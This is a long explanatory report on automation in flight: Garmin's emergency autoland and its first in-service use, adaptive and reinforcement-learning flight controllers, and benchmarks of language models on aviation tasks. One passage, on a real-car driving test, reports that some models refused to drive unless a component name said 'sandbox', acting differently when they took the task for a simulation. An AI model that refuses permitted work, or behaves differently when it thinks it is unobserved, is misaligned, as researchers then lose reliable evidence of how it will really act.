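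AVweb's *Garmin’s Autoland*, published shortly before certification, describes what would happen if the engine stopped during an automatic diversion. The autopilot would keep the aircraft above its stalling speed as it descended, but the aircraft would probably come down away from an airport with its landing gear up. Preventing a stall would help, since low speed near the ground was one of the Hudson crew's main difficulties. But the system would not choose a field or river to land on, and nothing in the article suggests that Garmin designed it to land without engine power.

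Garmin sells a separate function, Smart Glide, for engine failures in single-engine aircraft. According to Garmin's *Autonomí Autonomous Safety-enhancing Technologies*, it estimates how far the aircraft can glide, recommends an airport within range and can have the autopilot fly there at the best gliding speed. If no airport is within range, it alerts the pilot. Atkins proposed a similar function after the Hudson ditching. However, the pilot takes over near the airport, judges the remaining height and lands, so Garmin has automated landing only for aircraft with a working engine.

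Garmin also assumed that nobody on board could fly. Straub told The Air Current that the chances of a good outcome are very low once a flight has lost its pilots. Partly for this reason, regulators accepted a lower standard of reliability than they do for airliner systems, which have two or three sets of key equipment. Neither Garmin nor the FAA has said exactly which requirements the regulators relaxed.

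The reasoning is sound for the intended emergency, which can be illustrated with invented figures. Suppose the system lands safely 95 times in 100, and passengers whose only pilot is unconscious would otherwise survive 5 times in 100. The system then prevents 90 fatal accidents per 100 such emergencies. Now suppose two alert pilots in the same aircraft would land safely 999 times in 1,000. If they handed over completely to the system, fatal accidents would rise from 1 to 50 per 1,000 landings. Regulators certified the system for particular emergencies only, because it can greatly improve safety when the only pilot is unconscious but reduce it when alert pilots could land the aircraft themselves.

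### The King Air over Colorado

The first crew to rely on the system in an emergency, on 20 December 2025, was conscious. They were flying a Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engine turboprop, from Aspen, Colorado, with no passengers. King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* gives the aircraft's year of manufacture as 1984. A workshop had added the autoland in February 2025.

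As the aircraft climbed through 23,000 feet, the cabin suddenly lost pressure, and both pilots put on oxygen masks. The emergency descent and then the autoland engaged automatically, and the computer chose Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver. According to the operator's statement in AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation*, the pilots decided to leave the system on and monitor it. They were in cloud over mountains, ice was forming on the aircraft, and they did not know why the pressure had gone. The operator also cited the system's "binary (all-or-nothing)" design, which meant the pilots could not take back some tasks and leave others to the computer.

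The system repeatedly broadcast that the pilot was incapacitated. It treats a lack of response as incapacitation and had no message for a crew who were awake and had chosen not to intervene. Another pilot heard one of the crew report the pressure loss on the emergency frequency, apparently through an oxygen mask. The crew could not change frequency without cancelling the autoland. The tower controller believed the King Air had no working radio, cleared it to land on any runway and kept other traffic away. News outlets first reported that the pilot had been incapacitated, and ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025) carries a correction.

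The system had plenty of time. One broadcast gave the aircraft's position as two miles from the airport, 19 minutes before landing, which is more than five times as long as Flight 1549 stayed in the air after the bird strike. The aircraft flew a wide circle before lining up with runway 30 right. The tower reported a wind of only 6 knots, which gives a crosswind of about 5 knots on that runway. The landing was therefore a mild test of the crosswind software that Garmin had found hard to write, although the weather was difficult earlier in the flight. Nobody was hurt, and the aircraft flew on to Oklahoma the next day.

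Pilots were divided over the crew's use of the system. The approved flight manual limits it to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation, but the operator relied on a rule that lets a captain depart from any other rule as far as an emergency requires. The crew's reasons were sensible, and they were not depending on the system completely because they could disconnect it. However, the manual contained little guidance on supervising it. According to The Air Current, the manual does not mention that the system cannot perform a go-around and has little information about how it might fail in flight.

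The FAA said it was investigating, and the NTSB was gathering information to decide whether to investigate too. Neither appears to have published findings since, so most of what is known comes from the operator, Garmin and radio recordings. These sources agree on the main events, but no independent body has reported why the cabin lost pressure or how accurately the autopilot flew.

In October 2026, Daleo still counted only one recorded emergency activation (*More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, 2026). Garmin had called the King Air flight the first use "from start-to-finish", which doesn't show how often pilots have cancelled an activation. A count of those cases would help show how often the system engages when nobody needs it.

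The King Air flight is evidence that the automatic trigger, choice of airport, radio calls and landing work together outside a test programme. But the engines, controls and navigation equipment all worked, and the designers had written a trigger for exactly this failure.

### From small aircraft to airliners

Emergency autoland is spreading quickly among small aircraft. The British regulator counted more than 800 new aircraft with it in mid-2024, and *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* (Walsh, 2026) reports more than 2,500 aircraft of over 15 models. It reached piston-engined aircraft in 2025 and twin-engine jets in February 2026, with the HondaJet (AIN, *Emergency Autoland Reshaping General Aviation Market*, 2026). In September 2026 Pilatus announced American and European approval for autoland on the PC-12 PRO, a single-engine turboprop. Pilatus had been delivering the aircraft with the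 equipment on board but had to wait for separate approval of the landing function (Ryan, *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval*, 2026).

AVweb's *Skyryse Plans ‘Universal’ Autoland for Helicopters, Airplanes* reports that Skyryse, a competitor, wants to offer emergency autoland on both helicopters and airplanes, though regulators have not certified it. According to AIN, Skyryse demonstrated automated touchdowns from autorotation in a modified Robinson R66 helicopter in 2025. In autorotation, air flowing up through the rotor keeps it turning without engine power, and the pilot uses the energy stored in the rotor to soften the landing. A computer can therefore land a helicopter without engine power, at least in a demonstration. But a helicopter can land in a much smaller space than an airliner and needs little or no forward speed at touchdown.

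Airliner manufacturers have automated other parts of the flight. DeGeurin (December 2026) reported in *Planes already fly themselves. Computers can help them take off now too* that Brazil's regulator had certified an automatic take-off system for the Embraer E195-E2, the first such approval for a commercial aircraft. The pilot still sets the power and keeps the aircraft straight on the runway, while the software controls pitch and bank as the nose rises and during the initial climb. Embraer says the greater consistency will let airlines carry more passengers or fuel from short runways. The system is probably fixed-rule automation, since it handles a short, well-defined manoeuvre. It is meant to make normal take-offs more precise.

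Automatic emergency descent is closer to Garmin's work. If an Airbus A350 loses cabin pressure and its pilots do not respond to the warning, the autopilot can start a descent to a safer altitude. This too is fixed-rule automation. It gives the crew a chance to recover but leaves the diversion and landing to them.

Airbus used machine learning in a trial called Autonomous Taxi, Take-Off and Landing (ATTOL), which ended in 2020. The company reported more than 500 test flights, most of them with an A350-1000 test aircraft collecting video to develop image-recognition software. In six of the flights, the aircraft made a series of automatic take-offs and landings, using cameras to find the runway instead of the usual radio beams. The system used machine learning to interpret the camera images, but not to control the aircraft. The trial showed that an airliner can land automatically without radio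 beams, but the aircraft was undamaged and test pilots were watching.

In January 2023 Airbus announced tests of DragonFly, also on an A350-1000. The crew acted as if they were incapacitated, and the system chose an airport, planned a route around weather and terrain, and landed. For the landing, it combined image recognition with other sensors and conventional guidance calculations. DragonFly therefore did most of what Garmin's autoland does, but on a large airliner and only in a trial. Airbus's announcements did not include failure rates for either system. Companies such as Merlin are testing broader AI pilots, but those are not yet in airline service.

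These systems are best able to save an aircraft like the 1999 Learjet, which could still fly after its pilots were incapacitated. The evidence for this is good. Airliners have landed automatically for decades, and a certified system is installed on thousands of small aircraft and has worked in one emergency. On Flight 1549, an ordinary automatic landing system would have had no thrust to follow the radio beam to the runway, and Garmin's would have been outside its stated limits. None of the certified systems has an approved way to land an aeroplane that has lost all its engines or all its hydraulics.

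## Flight tests of adaptive and learned controllers

The certified landing systems all assume that the aircraft responds normally to its controls. Since the 1960s, engineers have flight-tested experimental controllers for aircraft that no longer respond normally. They have usually simulated damage in software and kept a test pilot ready to take over, so most of these tests were milder than a real emergency.

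### Why damage defeats an ordinary autopilot

An autopilot corrects an error by moving a control, and a number called a gain sets how far the control moves for an error of a given size. The right gain changes with speed and altitude. In *Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control*, a thesis at Delft University of Technology, Neumark (2025) explains that engineers tune separate gains for many flight conditions and that the flight computer interpolates between them. All of these gains are tuned for an undamaged aircraft.

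Ailerons are the hinged surfaces on the wings that roll an aircraft. Suppose each degree of aileron movement normally rolls the aircraft at two degrees per second. To roll at ten degrees per second, the autopilot moves the ailerons five degrees. If damage halves their effect, the same movement rolls the aircraft at only five degrees per second.

An ordinary autopilot can tolerate a small change like this, because it keeps correcting as long as an error remains. Larger damage can make its corrections too weak, or make the aircraft so unstable that each correction overshoots. Damage can also give a control a new side effect. If one half of the horizontal tail jams, using the other half to raise the nose will also roll the aircraft. Engineers could prepare gains for a particular failure, but Neumark points out that the list of possible failures is endless.

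Loss of control caused 61% of deaths in commercial flight accidents between 2009 and 2018, according to *Soft Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fault-Tolerant Flight Control* (Dally and van Kampen, 2022). Better controllers for damaged aircraft would prevent only some of these deaths, because loss of control also includes stalls in undamaged aircraft, such as Air France Flight 447.

### Correcting the gains in flight

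An adaptive controller changes its own gains during the flight. In a common design, the computer runs a reference model, which is a small simulation of how the aircraft should respond to each command. It compares the real motion with the simulated motion and uses the difference to correct the gains. A simple version for roll has two equations:

aileron movement = *k* × *r*

d*k*/d*t* = −*γ* × *e* × *r*

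Here *r* is the roll rate that the pilot or autopilot commands, and *k* is the gain, scaled so that 1 is correct for the undamaged aircraft. The error *e* is the actual roll rate minus the reference model's. The positive number *γ* sets how fast the gain changes.

Suppose the command is ten degrees per second and damage has halved the ailerons' effect. The aircraft rolls at five degrees per second, so *e* is −5. If *γ* is 0.01, the gain starts to rise by 0.5 per second. The error shrinks as the gain rises, and the gain settles at 2. The ailerons then move twice as far, which restores the normal roll rate without the computer identifying the damage. If the aircraft responds instantly, the gain reaches about 1.6 after two seconds and 1.95 after six.

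Under the same equations, adaptation can make an aircraft unstable. If an aileron reaches the end of its travel, a higher gain produces no more roll, but the error remains and the gain keeps rising. The gain may then be far too high when the aircraft slows its roll or enters thicker air. If damage reverses the effect of a control, the adaptation rule changes the gain in the wrong direction and the error grows.

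Delays in the sensors and actuators can also make the controller unstable. In this example the gain approaches its correct value at a rate of 0.5 per second. By a standard result for delayed feedback, such a process becomes unstable when the rate multiplied by the delay exceeds π/2, so the limit here is a delay of about 3.1 seconds. Raising *γ* tenfold would speed up recovery but cut the limit to 0.31 seconds. Because the rate depends on the square of *r*, also doubling the roll command would cut the limit to about 0.08 seconds. A controller that is stable in gentle turns may therefore become unstable in a violent manoeuvre, when a damaged aircraft might most need it.

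If *r* is zero, the gain does not change. Flying straight and level provides little information about how an aircraft's controls have changed, so some adaptive controllers deliberately move the control surfaces slightly to find out.

### NASA's experiments with damaged and unstable aircraft

Engineers first flew self-adjusting flight controls on the X-15 rocket aircraft in the 1960s. The X-15 flew from dense air to the edge of space, so the effect of its controls varied widely. One of the three aircraft had a controller that raised its gain until the control surfaces began to oscillate slightly, then lowered it. This controller worked on dozens of flights.

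On 15 November 1967 an electrical disturbance affected this aircraft during a climb to 266,000 feet. The pilot, Michael Adams, let the nose drift away from the direction of flight, and the aircraft entered a spin at about five times the speed of sound. He recovered from the spin, but the controller then drove the tail surfaces rapidly up and down. Its gain stayed close to maximum as the aircraft dived into thicker air, where the gain should have fallen. The oscillation broke the aircraft apart and killed Adams. He had probably contributed to the accident by misreading an instrument and becoming disoriented, but the controller also failed in a combination of conditions that its designers had not planned for.

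NASA's best-known landing without flight controls did not use an adaptive controller. After United Flight 232 lost its hydraulics and its crew steered with the engines by hand, engineers wrote software to do the same. On 29 August 1995 the test pilot Gordon Fullerton used it to land an MD-11, a three-engined airliner, at Edwards Air Force Base in California. He set the direction and descent angle with the autopilot's knobs, and the computer moved the throttles. The aircraft made three landings without its normal flight controls, including hands-off landings that followed a runway's radio beam. The test crew also flew it at altitude with all three hydraulic systems switched off.

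This was fixed-rule automation for a known failure. Nobody had prepared for this emergency in 1989, but six years later, once engineers understood it, software could handle it. The system needs working engines, so it could not have helped Flight 1549. Airlines have not adopted it. Human crews can sometimes do the same by hand. In 2003 a missile destroyed the hydraulics of a DHL Airbus A300 freighter over Baghdad, and its three crew members landed it using only engine thrust to control it, and all survived.

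In the mid-2000s NASA tested an adaptive neural network on a modified F-15 fighter. Software froze one side of the horizontal tail while pilots tried to hold formation with another aircraft, both with and without the network. Engineers had chosen the failure in advance, but the network had to adapt to it during the flight, changing its weights to compensate for differences between the aircraft's motion and a reference model's. The network generally improved control of pitch, but it also made the aircraft harder to fly in roll, where pilots tended to overcorrect and rock it from side to side.

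NASA could take greater risks with AirSTAR, a programme that flew a jet-powered model airliner at 5.5% of full size. In 2010 a pilot on the ground flew it using an adaptive controller that Naira Hovakimyan had helped develop. She later became a leader of the "Sully factor" autopilot project. The controller can change its gains quickly without passing every rapid fluctuation to the control surfaces, because it limits how quickly corrections reach them. When software moved some of the surfaces to remove the model's natural stability in pitch and roll, the controller kept it flyable. Again the engineers had chosen the disturbance, but they had not given the controller separate settings for it. Hovakimyan's team later flew the same kind of controller on a crewed Learjet that could imitate less stable aircraft.

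*Adaptive autopilot design and implementation for Cessna Citation* (2026) reports that, in a research flight simulator, new adaptive autopilots followed altitude, heading and vertical speed better than the one on board a Citation X business jet. The tests included turbulence and gusts but apparently no damage to the aircraft.

### Training a controller by trial and error

Reinforcement learning is one way to train a controller. A neural network receives a simulated aircraft's speed, angles and other measurements and outputs control movements. The training program calculates a reward, which is higher when the aircraft closely follows the commands it is given, and adjusts the network's weights to make actions that led to high rewards more likely. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) puts the number of simulated interactions at thousands to millions.

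An action can look good at first and cause trouble several seconds later, so the program adds up future rewards, giving less weight to distant ones:

total = reward₀ + *d* × reward₁ + *d*² × reward₂ + …

The discount *d* is between 0 and 1. A second network, the critic, learns to estimate this total, and its estimates guide changes to the first network, the actor.

Dally and van Kampen used a version of this method called soft actor-critic to control a simulated Cessna Citation business jet. The reward penalised errors in pitch, roll and sideslip, which is the angle at which the aircraft slides sideways through the air. Sideslip counted four times as much as the others because it is normally small. Training also rewarded some randomness so that the actor would try many ways of flying. After training, the actor flew without randomness and its weights stayed fixed.

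The finished controller adjusted the elevator, ailerons and rudder 100 times a second, in small steps to prevent jerky movements. An ordinary autothrottle held the speed. In a climbing turn at 40° of bank, the average error was 2.64% of the command range. The controller also completed the turn in six failure cases, which the university's record of the work, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control*, calls "unforeseen". They included a rudder jammed at 15°, ailerons that had lost 70% of their effect, ice, structural damage, and a centre of gravity that had moved backwards.

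The controller used the same learned rule for all these failures, without diagnosing them or adjusting the rule to suit them. The rule worked over a wider range of conditions than the training covered. The controller therefore needs no time to adapt, but it gives no warning when a failure lies outside that range. The researchers also chose the six failures themselves, assumed perfect sensors, and tested a turn rather than a landing.

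Other researchers combine training with adaptation. Teirlinck and van Kampen took a controller trained beforehand and added a part that learns in flight. In simulation, this reduced tracking errors modestly, by 0.74% and 5.46% in two of their comparisons. Yuksek and Inalhan, in *Reinforcement learning based closed-loop reference model adaptive flight control system design*, instead trained a network to adjust the reference model of an adaptive controller, to improve the aircraft's response while the controller's gains were still settling.

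### Thirty-six trials on a business jet

Researchers from Delft and the German Aerospace Center flight-tested a reinforcement-learning controller on a Citation II between November 2022 and December 2023. It was a different type from Dally and van Kampen's controller. It had no training before take-off and no model of the aircraft, and the researchers erased what it had learned after each trial. Konatala, Milz and colleagues (2024) describe how it worked in *Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws on CS-25-Class Aircraft*.

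For the first 20 to 25 seconds, the software moved the control surfaces in a set pattern and measured the result. From this it estimated two tables of numbers, *F* and *G*:

next change in motion ≈ *F* × latest change in motion + *G* × latest change in controls

*G* describes what each control does. The software then used these estimates to find control movements that would reduce future errors. In the first trials it finished learning before it started following commands, but in later ones it kept updating its estimates throughout, up to 1,000 times a second.

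*Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (Konatala, Müller and colleagues, 2024) lists 36 trials and whether each met the design specification.

| Trials | Number | Met the specification |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022, first tests | 8 | 4 |
| August 2023, including some with landing gear or flaps extended beforehand | 13 | 12 |
| December 2023, gear and flaps set beforehand | 9 | 9 |
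| December 2023, gear or flaps moved during the trial, up to 15° of flap | 4 | 4 |
| December 2023, flaps moved to 40° during the trial | 2 | 0 |

The improvement after 2022 is real progress, and this was the first controller of its kind to fly on an aircraft certified to the standards for large aeroplanes. But none of the trials involved a failure. The researchers used landing gear and flaps in place of damage because both change the airflow around the aircraft. They had already studied these changes in simulation, but the controller had no information about them.

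The two failures in the last row are the most relevant to an emergency. When the pilots extended the flaps to 40° before switching on the controller, it flew acceptably, with slight oscillations. When they extended the flaps to 40° while the controller was flying, it missed the specification both times. Real damage is also sudden, and a broken wing would probably affect the aircraft more than extending the flaps does.

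The software made a more basic error in two of the 2022 trials, estimating some effects with the wrong sign. In one of those trials, it issued commands in the wrong direction. The pilots of the research aircraft could take over, but an airliner that had to rely on such a controller after its normal controls failed would need a way to detect a wrong estimate at once.

The tests also covered a narrow range of conditions. The aircraft flew between about 2,000 and 3,650 metres, at 177 to 206 knots, and in each trial the controller handled only pitch or only roll while the other controls stayed still. The researchers did not test an engine failure or verify performance in turbulence. The learning period would be a serious drawback in an emergency near the ground. On Flight 1549, 25 seconds was long enough to lose most of the chance of reaching a runway.

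### The gap between simulation and flight

Reinforcement learning in a simulator avoids the risk of learning in the air, but the simulator never matches the aircraft exactly. Real sensors have noise and small constant errors, measurements arrive late, and actuators have limited speed. A network trained without these effects may rely on simulator behavior that the aircraft lacks, such as an elevator that responds instantly.

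Neumark criticises earlier Delft work, including Dally and van Kampen's, for simplifying the sensors and actuators too much. He trained a network with short-term memory as a controller, so that it could use the sequence of recent measurements to compensate for delay. He trained it on a simple model of the Citation and tested it on a more detailed one, as a stand-in for the move to a real aircraft. Noise and actuator limits affected it much less than a network without memory, and it handled delays better than both that network and an ordinary controller. The test covered only pitch, and he left real flights for later.

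*Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs* (2021) describes a controller that was trained in simulation and then flew a real small drone with no further learning. It performed about as well as a widely used conventional autopilot. The researchers found that training had to include long actuator delays and variations in the simulated drone's behaviour. This is good evidence that a learned controller can fly an undamaged aircraft outside the simulator. They did not test damage, though varied training is also a plausible way to prepare for it.

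Random variation may still miss the worst cases. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) trains a controller against a second program that searches for disturbances the controller handles badly. This controller followed its path more accurately than one trained on random disturbances, and moved its controls less. It has also not yet been tested in flight. The search can find only disturbances that the simulation includes, so the controller is not trained for types of damage that nobody has modelled.

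Haitham Baomar and Peter Bentley's neural network for the Boeing 787, which learned by copying pilots, has the same gap. According to Kelvey, Baomar says it coped with extreme weather it had never met in training. But such weather makes a familiar task harder rather than creating a new one, because the aircraft and its controls still work normally. In earlier simulator work, the system learned procedures for engine failures and fires, but it learned them from pilots' demonstrations.

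Baomar told Kelvey that "the technology is ready" and that regulators probably were not. The simulator results do not support the first claim for damaged aircraft. A high-quality airliner simulator is accurate for ordinary flight because manufacturers check it against flight data, but nobody can collect such data for most kinds of severe damage. A network that lands successfully in those simulated conditions may be suited only to the simulator's estimate of how the damaged aircraft would fly.

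### Learned controllers in fighters, and a crash with another cause

The most demanding flights by learned controllers have been in the X-62A, an F-16 fighter that the US Air Force modified to imitate other aircraft and run experimental software. Between December 2022 and September 2023, it made 21 flights with software that teams had trained largely by reinforcement learning in simulated combat. In September 2023, it flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour.

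Safety pilots sat in the X-62A but did not need to take over during the dogfights. A learned controller can therefore handle a fast, changing situation in a full-size aircraft, including an opponent's unscripted moves. However, the teams had trained for this specific task, and they changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the course of the flights. Because the aircraft was undamaged, the tests do not show how the software would respond to a jammed control.

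On 6 April 2026 another military aircraft, the YFQ-42A, crashed shortly after take-off in California. General Atomics is developing the uncrewed jet to fly alongside Air Force fighters. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was destroyed. In *Autonomous cargo ops gets approval in the US*, the newsletter writer Sam Chandra (2026) described it as "AI-piloted" and took the crash as a reminder that autonomous flight is still hard.

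General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an autopilot miscalculation of the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company and the Air Force reviewed the accident together, changed the software and resumed flights on 21 May. *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) reports that by December a YFQ-42A had fired a missile from its internal weapons bay at a simulated target.

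In *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Trimble, 2026), David Alexander, president of the company's aircraft division, said the fault lay in a new autopilot for hard manoeuvres, which used a method called nonlinear inversion. This kind of autopilot uses equations that predict how the aircraft will respond to its controls, and solves them in reverse to find the control movements for a desired motion. If the equations contain the wrong weight or balance, the control movements will be wrong too.

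This was fixed-rule automation, so the crash is not evidence about learned controllers. It more closely reflects a basic weakness of ordinary autopilots, because the software's figures for the aircraft did not match the real one, even without any damage. The designers knew weight and balance mattered but did not find the error before the flight. Alexander said the new autopilot had flown only about 43 times, while the company's standard one had 9.3 million flight hours. The standard autopilot's record is weak evidence about new software that does a different job.

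### AI pilots on trial in cargo aircraft

Companies developing AI pilots for civil use have mostly chosen the Cessna Caravan, a single-engine turboprop that often carries cargo. Merlin Labs has flown one on hundreds of test flights. On a flight in Rhode Island with CNN reporter Pete Muntean aboard, the test pilot kept his hands off the controls from take-off to touchdown. The system used a language model to understand instructions from a mock air traffic controller and answered over the radio in a synthetic voice. When the system proposed a new course, the test pilot said "Authorize" before the aircraft turned.

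The test pilot called landing in a slight crosswind a challenging problem for the automation, which suggests that the system had handled fewer difficult landings than ordinary airliner autopilots have. The system can understand the radio, an advance over Garmin's emergency autoland, which cannot follow a controller's instructions. But this is a separate skill from flying a damaged aircraft, and the demonstration involved no failure.

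Merlin is still seeking FAA certification, and its Caravan flies as an experimental aircraft. The US Air Force has given the company a contract worth more than $100 million to bring the system to C-130 cargo aircraft. If Merlin publishes how often the military crews have to intervene, and why, the C-130 flights could provide much better evidence than a demonstration for a journalist.

Reliable Robotics is also automating the Caravan, with a remote pilot supervising from the ground. In November 2023 it flew one with nobody on board. Chandra reported in April 2026 that the company had completed more than 50 scripted encounters with other aircraft to test its collision-avoidance system. The FAA had also chosen the company for a programme that allows some cargo flights before full certification, on routes between Albuquerque, Santa Fe and Durango. Wisk, a Boeing subsidiary, was to collect data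 on automated flights in Texas under the same programme.

Chandra writes that the cargo flights would have no pilot on board, but entry to the programme does not prove this on its own. Neither company had a certified autonomous aircraft at the time. Both are starting with routine flight, where they can collect many hours of data. Collision avoidance would fill a gap in Garmin's system. A remote pilot could also help with decisions, but only while the radio link works and the aircraft still responds to its controls.

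## Language models tested in cockpits and flight simulators

Most learned controllers flown so far move the controls but do not diagnose failures or choose an airport. A language-model agent might do those two tasks, because it can read warnings, recall what it learned from manuals and describe a plan. Researchers have mostly tested four abilities separately: knowing aviation facts, predicting how an aircraft will move, carrying out an emergency procedure, and controlling the flight path.

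### Two ways to act on an aircraft

A language model produces text, so it needs other software to turn that text into actions. One method is the tool call, in which the model writes the name of a function and a setting in a fixed format, ordinary software carries out the instruction, and the result comes back as text. In the simulated cockpit that Yuan and colleagues built for AeroCopilotBench, the model has four tools for listing the aircraft's systems, reading an instrument, setting a control and declaring the task finished. To switch on a fuel pump, the model names the pump and the required position. Eight more tools look up information such as weather, airport data and regulations.

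In the other method, the model writes a control program. The program might read the pitch angle many times a second and move the elevator in proportion to the difference from the target angle. Once running, it is fixed-rule automation written by a model instead of an engineer. The model then doesn't have to respond quickly, but the program handles only the situations the model allowed for, and something else has to fly the aircraft while the model rewrites the program.

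### The aircraft moves while the model computes

*Vision-Language Models as copilots for Autonomous UAV Navigation* (2026) reports response times for models that guided a simulated drone from camera images. The fastest, Moondream 2, took 0.70 seconds on average. Llama 3.2 Vision took 5.67 seconds on average and 8.36 at its slowest.

An airliner gliding at 200 knots travels about 1,900 feet in the 5.67 seconds the model takes to answer. The loss of height matters more near the ground. Flight 1549 was descending at 12.5 feet per second when it touched the water, and at that rate it would lose 71 feet in that time. Sullenberger began pulling back on the stick at about 100 feet, so a model that slow could have sent one or two commands during the flare.

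The slowest model still guided the drone best. A faster model, which averaged 2.66 seconds, succeeded in only a third of its runs in poor conditions, and the drone stayed close to its path whenever the guidance was correct, however long it took. A related paper, *Stress-Query and Temporal Reliability of Vision-Language Models as copilots* (2026), describes the fixed-rule program that lets the drone tolerate the delay. The program sends speed commands 30 to 50 times a second, slows the drone while the model computes, and brings it back if it passes its target during that time. An airliner can fly steadily on autopilot while it waits for the model, but it can't slow below its stalling speed or back up, and without engines it loses height throughout the wait.

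Tool calls add their own delay. In *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026), a script with no language model took a median of 0.71 seconds to send a command to a drone and get a reply. Models' timing was also poor. On one flight, a model told to hover for ten seconds waited 41.3 seconds before its next command. The error mattered little for a hovering drone, but an airliner at 200 knots would have flown 1.7 nautical miles too far.

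Engineers can reduce the problem of delay by splitting the work between a slow system and a fast one. Li, Gong and colleagues did this for a simulated car in *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (2026). A language model updated its representation of the scene at a low rate, and a faster component used the latest version to produce a new steering and speed command every 50 milliseconds. The car completed an average of 94% of the route, compared with 37% for a system that repeated old commands while the model was busy. This suggests that delay alone need not rule out language models if a faster component handles the controls.

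General-purpose models are still slow when they drive directly, as a test on a real car showed in September 2026. In the test, called DrivingBench, three researchers had four models steer a Toyota Corolla along a course of about 130 metres between cones. Only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished, on its second attempt, in 5 minutes and 22 seconds. In one run of about 190 seconds, the car moved for only 31 seconds and spent the rest waiting for the model, according to Srugim's *נתנו למודלי AI שונים לנהוג ברכב אמיתי*. Playtech's *Cercetătorii au lăsat GPT-6 Astra, Grok și Claude să conducă o mașină* reports that the researchers said perception was the main difficulty, and that the models often misjudged which side of the cones to take.

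According to Hi-News.ru's *Впервые нейросети посадили за руль настоящего автомобиля. Доехала только одна*, the car began to brake whenever a command expired, so a late answer only delayed the car. Some of the models, especially GPT-6 Astra, also refused at times to drive a real car because of the danger. They drove consistently only after the researchers added the word "sandbox" to the name of a software component. In an aircraft emergency, a refusal would itself be a failure. The refusals also weaken evidence from simulators, because a model that acts readily in what it takes for a simulation may refuse in a real cockpit.

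### Aviation knowledge

*Pre-Flight* (Brooker and Hughes, 2026) tested 44 models on 300 multiple-choice questions. The best model at the end of June 2026, GPT-5.5, answered 82.7% correctly, up from about 75% for the best model in early 2025. Aviation professionals scored about 95% in a small, informal quiz at a conference.

The difference is hard to interpret. About half the questions concern airport ground operations, such as where to place safety cones around a parked aircraft, and nearly all the rest cover regulations. Brooker and Hughes designed the test for business uses and excluded safety-critical ones. They also found errors in their answer key after noticing that almost every model agreed on a different answer. The real gap between the models and the experts may therefore be somewhat smaller than the measured one.

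Yuan and colleagues tested whether models can apply what they know about flying. They gave six models 1,200 questions drawn from flight manuals, regulations and the handbooks of two light aircraft, then compared the scores with the models' results on emergency tasks in those aircraft. The models answered 74% to 89% of the questions correctly but completed only 12% to 59% of the emergency runs. Qwen3.5-397B and DeepSeek-v4-pro scored about the same on the questions, but Qwen completed 18.7% of the emergency runs and DeepSeek 46.1%. A good score on a written test is therefore weak evidence that a model can handle an emergency.

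### Predicting the next second of flight

Pilots constantly anticipate where the aircraft will be and how fast it will be going. *PilotBench* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, April 2026) tested how well 41 language models could predict an aircraft's next position, speed and attitude from the preceding readings. The team recorded 38 hours of flying in two types of light aircraft and divided it into 708 segments.

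In one comparison, a forecasting program built for flight data had an average error score of 7.0, while the language models scored between 11 and 14 (lower is better). The language models did fairly well in cruise and descent. In the climb and on approach, when speed, height and configuration change together, their scores rose above 13, while the specialised program's stayed below 8. Several things are also likely to change at once in an emergency, so these results favour using specialised software for short-term prediction.

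*FLY-EVAL++* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, September 2026) extended the test to 66 models and added predictions several seconds ahead. Only 21 models returned complete, readable answers often enough for the full evaluation. DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 3 Pro tied at 91.8% for overall accuracy, but DeepSeek scored 64.5% for safety and Gemini 92.7%.

The safety score measures only how close the model's predictions of airspeed, altitude and vertical speed were to the true values, and an airspeed error of five knots or more earns no points. The overall accuracy score averages 19 quantities, so a model can score well while getting the airspeed wrong. The gap between the two models shows that average accuracy can hide errors that matter to a pilot, but it does not show that Gemini would fly more safely. Both studies used recordings of ordinary flights, and no model's prediction affected what the aircraft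 did next.

### Emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit

AeroCopilotBench, from 2026, is the most thorough test of whether models can carry out emergency procedures. Yuan and colleagues took 12 types of emergency from the handbooks of the single-engine Cessna 172S and the twin-engine Piper PA-44-180. They varied the starting conditions to make 73 tasks, including engine failures, fires, electrical faults and landing gear that would not extend. Twelve models attempted each task three times, for a total of 2,628 runs.

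To restart an engine, a model had to put the fuel and ignition controls in the right positions, not just declare the engine running. The software then restarted the engine and changed the gauges. The tasks also had 259 safety constraints, such as keeping the cabin vents closed until an electrical fire was out. A run succeeded only if the model met every goal and never broke a constraint, even briefly. The software gave no warning when the model broke one.

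| Model | Runs that succeeded | Tasks with three successes, expected if runs were independent | Tasks with three successes, actual | Runs with no safety violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.6% | 38% | 53.4% | 97.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.4% | 21% | 42.5% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.7-max | 58.9% | 20% | 50.7% | 90.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 53.0% | 15% | 41.1% | 96.3% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 46.1% | 10% | 28.8% | 96.8% |
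| GLM-5.2 | 45.7% | 10% | 20.5% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 29.2% | 2% | 8.2% | 85.8% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 28.3% | 2% | 12.3% | 86.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 22.4% | 1% | 11.0% | 81.3% |
| Nex-N2-Pro | 21.0% | 1% | 2.7% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.7% | 1% | 5.5% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 12.3% | under 1% | 2.7% | 79.9% |

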